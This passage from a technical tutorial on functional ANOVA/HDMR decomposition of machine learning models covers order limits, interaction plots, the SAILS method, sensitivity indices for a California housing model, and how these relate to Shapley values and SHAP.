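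R² can stay flat at one order and still rise at a later one. For the majority vote, it is 0.75 at both T = 1 and T = 2, then 1 at T = 3, so an analyst who stopped because pairs added nothing would miss the three-way interaction. The level of R², together with anything known about the model's structure, is a better guide to when to stop than its latest improvement. For a tree ensemble, for instance, T never needs to exceed the depth of the trees.

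Held-out cases are important because extra terms always improve the fit on the cases used to estimate them. Asashiba and colleagues fitted main effects and pairs to a neural network with ten inputs, using 2,000 cases. The unexplained share of variance was 0.12 percent on those cases and 0.53 percent on 2,000 new ones, so the first figure understated the error more than fourfold. If held-out R² falls when T increases, the sample is too small for the extra terms. More cases are often easy to obtain, because the fit does not need the true outcomes.

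A basis that is too coarse can also cause a low R², as it did for the additive models in the previous section. The analyst should try finer intervals or higher polynomial degrees before raising T.

How high R² must be depends on the use. The typical difference between the fit and the model, as a share of the standard deviation of the predictions, is √(1 − R²). An R² of 0.96 leaves a typical difference of 20 percent, and 0.99 leaves 10 percent. An R² of 0.96 may be enough to plot the main patterns, but anyone replacing the model with the fit should also check the largest individual differences.

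If R² is still too low at T = 3, the analyst can try another output scale, such as scores instead of probabilities, or the logarithm of a positive output. Decomposing the model separately within narrower groups of cases may also help, since this reduces κ in the product example. If neither works, plots of one and two variables will omit an important part of what the model does, and the analyst should report the missing share with them.

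## Reading effects and interactions from the components

After an order limit is chosen, the remaining main effects are usually plotted as curves and the pairwise interactions as surfaces. Their values are in the units of the model's output and are added to the average prediction. In the example f = 1 + x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, with standard Gaussian inputs of correlation 1/2, the average is 1.5 and the main effect of x₁ is x₁ + 0.4(x₁² − 1). At x₁ = 2, this effect adds 3.2 to the average, before the main effect of x₂ and the interaction are included.

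### Main-effect curves

Each curve averages zero over the input distribution, so only differences in height between points on the curve matter. Bastian and Rabitz compared HDMR curves with partial dependence curves for their model of Californian house prices. The curves for income were similar, but those for latitude and longitude were generally lower under HDMR. Centring causes this vertical shift, which doesn't change the difference in the curve's height between any two latitudes.

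The curve of f₁ describes how predictions vary with x₁ across the population, which can differ from how any one case responds to a change in x₁. The example curve has its lowest point at x₁ = −1.25 and a slope of −0.6 at x₁ = −2. Raising x₁ with x₂ fixed changes f at the rate 1 + x₂, which averages zero among cases with x₁ = −2 because their x₂ averages −1. The downward slope comes from the quadratic term that the correlation adds to f₁.

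### Interaction surfaces

An interaction surface gives the amount by which a prediction exceeds or falls short of the sum of the lower-order components. To see how the prediction responds to x₁ at a known value of x₂, add the slice of the surface at that value to the main effect of x₁. In the example,

f₁(x₁) + f₁₂(x₁, 1) = 2x₁ − 0.5

f₁(x₁) + f₁₂(x₁, −1) = −0.5

The squared terms cancel, and the prediction rises by 2 per unit of x₁ when x₂ = 1 and does not change with x₁ when x₂ = −1, matching the rate 1 + x₂. A few such lines on one graph are often easier to read than a coloured surface. If x₁ also interacts with other inputs, the analyst must fix those inputs too and add their interactions with x₁.

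Where the interaction surface is positive, the model predicts more than the two separate curves alone would give, but the prediction itself may still be low. In the housing model, the interaction of latitude and longitude is positive in the far north and east of California, with large values in scattered eastern places, yet predicted prices there may still be below average.

### Describing the form of an interaction with SAILS

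It also helps to know whether an interaction has a simple form. Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues (2026), in *SAILS*, distinguish three forms. In a linear interaction, x₂ changes the effect of x₁ only by adding a straight line with a different slope. In a product-separable interaction, x₂ rescales a fixed curve in x₁, which need not be straight. The third form covers everything else, such as sin(πx₁x₂). The method has five steps:

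1. Divide the range of x₁ into intervals. For each case, compute the slope of the prediction across its interval, as for accumulated local effects.
2. Within each interval, fit these slopes with a sum of smooth curves, one for each other input. Since x₁ hardly varies there, differences between the slopes must come from interactions.
3. Test whether each curve is flat, and combine the results across intervals. Inputs with a combined value below 0.05 count as interacting with x₁.
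4. Compare an input's curves across the intervals. If one common curve fits them all with an R² of at least 0.9, the interaction is linear. If it fits only after dividing each curve by its value at a reference point, the interaction is product-separable.
5. Plot the common curve. For the third form, add up the slopes from left to right to recover the surface, and draw one line per interval.

In the example, the slope in x₁ is 1 + x₂. If the inputs are independent, every interval gives the same straight line in x₂, so the interaction is linear.

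Correlation between x₁ and x₂ distorts the comparison because the method centres each curve within its interval. In the interval around x₁ = z, the curve becomes x₂ − ρz, so the lines shift from one interval to the next. If the intervals contain equal numbers of cases, fitting a common curve gives an R² of only about 1 − ρ², or 0.75 at ρ = 1/2, so SAILS would not classify the interaction as linear.

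Heiß and colleagues tested the method on known functions of nine inputs, five of which interacted with x₁, using 1,000 cases and 30 repetitions. With independent inputs and only pairwise interactions, it identified every form correctly. It also detected interactions when inputs were correlated, and did not flag a noise input as interacting even though its correlation with x₁ was about 0.85. Recognising product-separable interactions was less reliable under correlation and much less reliable when the function contained higher-order interactions. Most errors were failures to recognise a simple form, and false findings of one were rare.

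SAILS was also used to examine how solar radiation interacts with the six other inputs in a boosted model of hourly electricity consumption in Tetouan, Morocco. The model explained 92 percent of the variance on new data, and the fitted curves explained 96 percent of the variation in the slopes. All six inputs interacted with radiation. None of these interactions had a simple form, although the one with wind speed was close to product-separable, with an R² of 0.889. The model predicted extra consumption when low radiation coincided with cold weather, which heating and lighting would explain, and when high radiation coincided with hot weather, which cooling would explain.

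The method has no theoretical guarantee yet. The test in step 3 assumes random errors, but the slopes come from a fixed model and have no random error, so the combined value is only a rule of thumb. Heiß and colleagues also have not proved that the fitted curves approximate the slopes of the functional ANOVA components. When the inputs are dependent, the form that SAILS finds may differ from the form of the HDMR interaction. In the example, the interaction has slope x₂ − 0.8x₁ in x₁, so it is not linear in their sense, even though the product x₁x₂ in the model is.

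### Structural, correlative and total indices

Plots show the shape of each component, while variance shares measure its size. With dependent inputs, the variance of f also includes covariances between components, so Li and Rabitz introduced separate indices for the two parts in 2012, which Bastian and Rabitz define as

structural index of u = Var(f_u) / Var(f)

correlative index of u = Σ Cov(f_u, f_v) / Var(f), summed over all v other than u

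The overall index is the sum of the two and equals Cov(f_u, f)/Var(f). The overall indices of all components add up to 1, because the components add up to f. A variable's total index is the sum of the overall indices of all components that contain it.

In the example at ρ = 1/2, the linear part of f₁ has variance 1 and the quadratic part has variance 0.4² × 2 = 0.32, so f₁ has variance 1.32, as does f₂. The linear parts contribute 0.5 to the covariance of f₁ and f₂, and the quadratic parts contribute 0.4² × 0.5 = 0.08, for a total of 0.58. The interaction has variance 0.45 and is uncorrelated with both main effects, so the variance of f is 2 × 1.32 + 2 × 0.58 + 0.45 = 4.25.

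| Component | Variance | Covariance with the others | Structural | Correlative | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 1.32 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| f₂ | 1.32 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| f₁₂ | 0.45 | 0 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Sum | 3.09 | 1.16 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 1 |

Each variable has a total index of 0.55. The two totals add up to 1.11, because both include the interaction.

At ρ = −1/2, the main effects vary as much as before but partly cancel, so the variance of f falls to 2.25. Each main effect has a structural index of 0.59, a correlative index of −0.19 and an overall index of 0.40. The structural indices add up to 1.37. This sum is below 1 only when the covariances are positive on balance, a condition that Bastian and Rabitz omit when they write that it is below 1 for dependent inputs.

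The overall index can be negative. For example, let f = x₁ + 0.5x₂, where x₁ and x₂ have unit variance and a correlation of −0.9. The variance of f is 1 + 0.25 − 0.9 = 0.35, and the overall index of x₂ is (0.25 − 0.45)/0.35 = −0.57. Although f depends on x₂, the main effect of x₂ mostly offsets that of x₁, so removing it would raise the variance from 0.35 to 1.

### The Californian housing model

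Bastian and Rabitz computed these indices for their housing model, a combination of boosted ensembles of depths one to three. They listed the components with an overall index of at least 0.01. The last column gives the same tree-based importance score as in their Ishigami test.

| Component | Structural | Correlative | Overall | Variable's total | Tree score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median income | 0.135 | 0.123 | 0.257 | 0.315 | 0.124 |
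| Latitude | 0.700 | −0.536 | 0.165 | 0.288 | 0.165 |
| Longitude | 0.659 | −0.522 | 0.137 | 0.281 | 0.206 |
| Average occupancy | 0.039 | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.131 | 0.148 |
| Average rooms | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.055 | 0.097 | 0.132 |
| Latitude and longitude | 0.056 | 0.017 | 0.073 | – | – |
| House age and occupancy | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.015 | – | – |
| Occupancy and longitude | 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.011 | – | – |

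Geography explains the negative values. California runs from north-west to south-east, so places further north are usually also further west. If predicted prices fall towards the north and rise towards the west, as TreeHFD's curves for the same data suggest, the two effects largely cancel, and their sum varies much less than either curve alone. If nearly all the negative covariance is between the main effects of latitude and longitude, their correlation is about −0.8.

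The ranking of the variables depends on the index. Latitude's structural index is five times that of income, but income has the highest overall index and, by a small margin, the highest total index. The tree score ranks longitude first and income fifth. No single index can rank such variables, because the variance that latitude contributes depends on longitude being in the model. It is more informative to report both the structural and overall indices and to treat latitude and longitude as a group. Their main effects and interaction together have an overall index of 0.37, compared with 0.26 for income.

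Bastian and Rabitz give the sum of the listed overall indices as 0.78, although the eight rows add up to 0.77. Part of the missing share belongs to components below the 0.01 threshold, but the total indices limit how large that part can be. The total indices add up to 1.19, and a component of k variables counts k times in that sum. The listed components account for 0.87 of it, so the small components can add up to at most about 0.18 if none is negative.

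At least 0.05 must therefore be missing for another reason. Bastian and Rabitz probably divided by the variance of the actual prices rather than that of the predictions, so the remainder would be price variation that the model does not reproduce. Their results for the Ishigami function support this, since the indices of the purely additive ensemble also sum to less than 1.

### From components to Shapley values

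Indices describe a whole population, but people often want an explanation of a single prediction. Shapley values, which divide each component equally among its variables, provide one number per input:

φᵢ(x) = Σ f_u(x_u) / |u|, summed over all sets u that contain i

The general definition of the Shapley value starts from a value v(u) for every set u of inputs and averages what input i adds over all orders in which the inputs can join. With two inputs, let v(u) be the sum of the components that use only inputs in u. Then x₁ adds f₁ if it joins first and f₁ + f₁₂ if it joins second, so its average contribution is f₁ + f₁₂/2, which matches the formula.

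At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, the example model's prediction is 6. The main effects are 3.2 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, and their interaction is 0.3. The Shapley values are 3.35 for x₁ and 1.15 for x₂, which add up to 4.5, the difference between this prediction and the average prediction.

Ferrere and colleagues note that these values equal standard SHAP values when the inputs are independent. SHAP, the most widely used family of Shapley methods in machine learning, takes v(u) to be the average prediction given the inputs in u. Under independence, this average is the sum of the HDMR components within u. Under dependence, the two differ, and so do the observational (conditional) and interventional (marginal) versions of SHAP. For the same prediction of 6, the three rules give:

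| Rule | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| HDMR | 3.35 | 1.15 |
| Interventional SHAP | 2.75 | 1.75 |
| Observational SHAP | 3.75 | 0.75 |

Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) prove in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* that inclusion–exclusion turns v into a decomposition of the model whenever v(u) depends only on the inputs in u and equals the prediction when u contains every input. Herren and Hahn (2022) connect the observational version with the functional ANOVA in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*. Hiabu, Meyer and Wright derive the components behind the interventional version in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*.

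The Shapley value hides interactions by dividing each one equally among its inputs. At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = −2, the example has a main effect of 3.2 for x₁ and an interaction of −6.9. The Shapley value of x₁ is the main effect plus half the interaction, 3.2 − 3.45 = −0.25, so x₁ appears almost irrelevant. Hiabu and colleagues give a case in which the interventional Shapley value of x₁ is exactly zero. For x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂ with a correlation of 0.3 between the inputs, at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −0.7, the main effect of 0.4 cancels half the interaction, which is −0.4. The Shapley value computed from the HDMR components is about 0.14 if the inputs are Gaussian.

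The same cancellation affects importance scores that average absolute Shapley values. Suppose f = x₁ + x₁x₂, where each input is independently 1 or −1 with equal probability. The Shapley value of x₁ has size 1.5 when x₂ = 1 and 0.5 when x₂ = −1, so its average size is 1. Hiabu and colleagues propose taking the absolute value of each part before adding, which gives 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. They also suggest scoring each interaction separately.

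Bordt and von Luxburg's n-Shapley values reveal interactions in stages by assigning contributions to groups of up to n inputs, so n = 1 gives ordinary Shapley values and n = d gives the full decomposition. They plotted the contribution of age in a nearest-neighbour model of income with ten inputs. For n = 1, people of the same age had widely different values. The scatter narrowed as n increased, and for n = 10 all the points lay on one curve. Scatter in an ordinary SHAP plot can therefore indicate interactions, although estimation noise can also cause it.

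Shapley values can also divide the variance of the output among the inputs. According to *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021), Owen proposed this in 2014, defining the value of a set of inputs as the share of variance they explain. With independent inputs, each input receives its own Sobol index plus an equal share of each interaction it takes part in. Owen and Prieur examined dependent inputs in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016).

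These Shapley effects are never negative and always add up to 1, which makes them attractive for data such as the housing coordinates. But an input can receive a share just because it is correlated with another. For f = x₁ and a correlation of 1/2, the unused input x₂ explains a quarter of the variance when it is added first and nothing when it is added second, so its Shapley effect is 0.125, even though all its HDMR indices are zero. The calculation can also require many model evaluations, which *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) identifies as an important practical issue.

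### Checks before relying on a plot

The first check is the held-out reconstruction R², which also guides the choice of order limit. Even a high R² can hide large errors for a small group of cases. Plotting the residual (the model's prediction minus the sum of the components) against each input helps to find them. Poor reconstruction appears as a bend or a widening band instead of even scatter around zero. Anyone explaining a particular decision should also check the residual for that case.

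The next step is to check whether each interaction still contains lower-order effects. Both Bénard and Ferrere and colleagues report the correlation between an interaction and its own main effects, but this correlation can be zero even when lower-order effects remain. This happens in the example, where a basis without squares gives the faulty interaction x₁x₂ − 1/2.

A more sensitive test divides the cases into groups with similar values of x₁ and averages the interaction within each group. Every average should be near zero. In the faulty example, the average near x₁ = 2 is about 1.5. On a surface plot, the same fault appears as a strip of roughly constant x₁ where nearly all the values at actual data points have the same sign.

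Checking whether the components are stable takes two tests. The first repeats the decomposition of the same model on resampled inputs to measure the components' estimation error. The second retrains the model on resampled data, or with a new random seed, and also shows whether the data determine the effects. If the curves vary only in the second test, the decomposition is reliable for each model, but equally plausible models have different effects.

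When two inputs are strongly correlated, a typical failure is that one curve becomes steeper whenever the other becomes flatter, while their sum hardly changes. In that case, only their joint effect is trustworthy. The latitude and longitude curves are obvious candidates for this test because they are large and mostly cancel. The number of inputs also matters. Bénard found that explainable boosting machines could be unstable on the superconductor data, which have 81 inputs.

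Finally, it helps to plot the density of the data under each curve or surface, for example by shading the background, as Ferrere and colleagues do for their age curve. Sharp turns at the ends of a curve and strong colours in an empty corner of a surface are warning signs. The example's largest interaction value so far, −6.9 at (2, −2), is at a point about 200 times less likely than (2, 2). The value is exact because it comes from a formula, but a fitted model would have almost no data there to support it.

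### Claims about the model, the data and causes

If a decomposition passes these checks, it supports claims about the model under the chosen input distribution, such as "the predicted price depends on latitude and longitude jointly". A missing interaction is evidence of no interaction only if the method could have found one. Bénard gives the example of GAMI-Net, an additive neural network that includes an interaction only if its variables have main effects. It would therefore omit the product of two independent inputs with mean zero, which has no main effects.

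Claims about the data require an accurate model too. If a model predicts house prices poorly, its income curve reflects the model's errors as well as the actual relation between income and prices. The analyst should report the model's accuracy on new outcomes next to the reconstruction R².

Causal claims need assumptions about how the data arose. Changing a model's input changes its prediction, but changing the corresponding quantity in the world may have a different effect. For example, median income may predict house prices partly because richer districts differ in other ways, so raising incomes in a district would not necessarily move prices along the curve.

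Hiabu and colleagues consider protected attributes that influence the other inputs and the outcome. Under their causal assumptions, deleting every component that contains a protected attribute removes its direct and indirect influence, provided the components come from marginal averages. HDMR components do not have this property when inputs are dependent. If x₁ is the protected attribute in the example, deleting its marginal components leaves 1 + x₂, while deleting its HDMR components leaves 1.1 + x₂ + 0.4x₂². The quadratic term comes from the correlation between x₁ and x₂.
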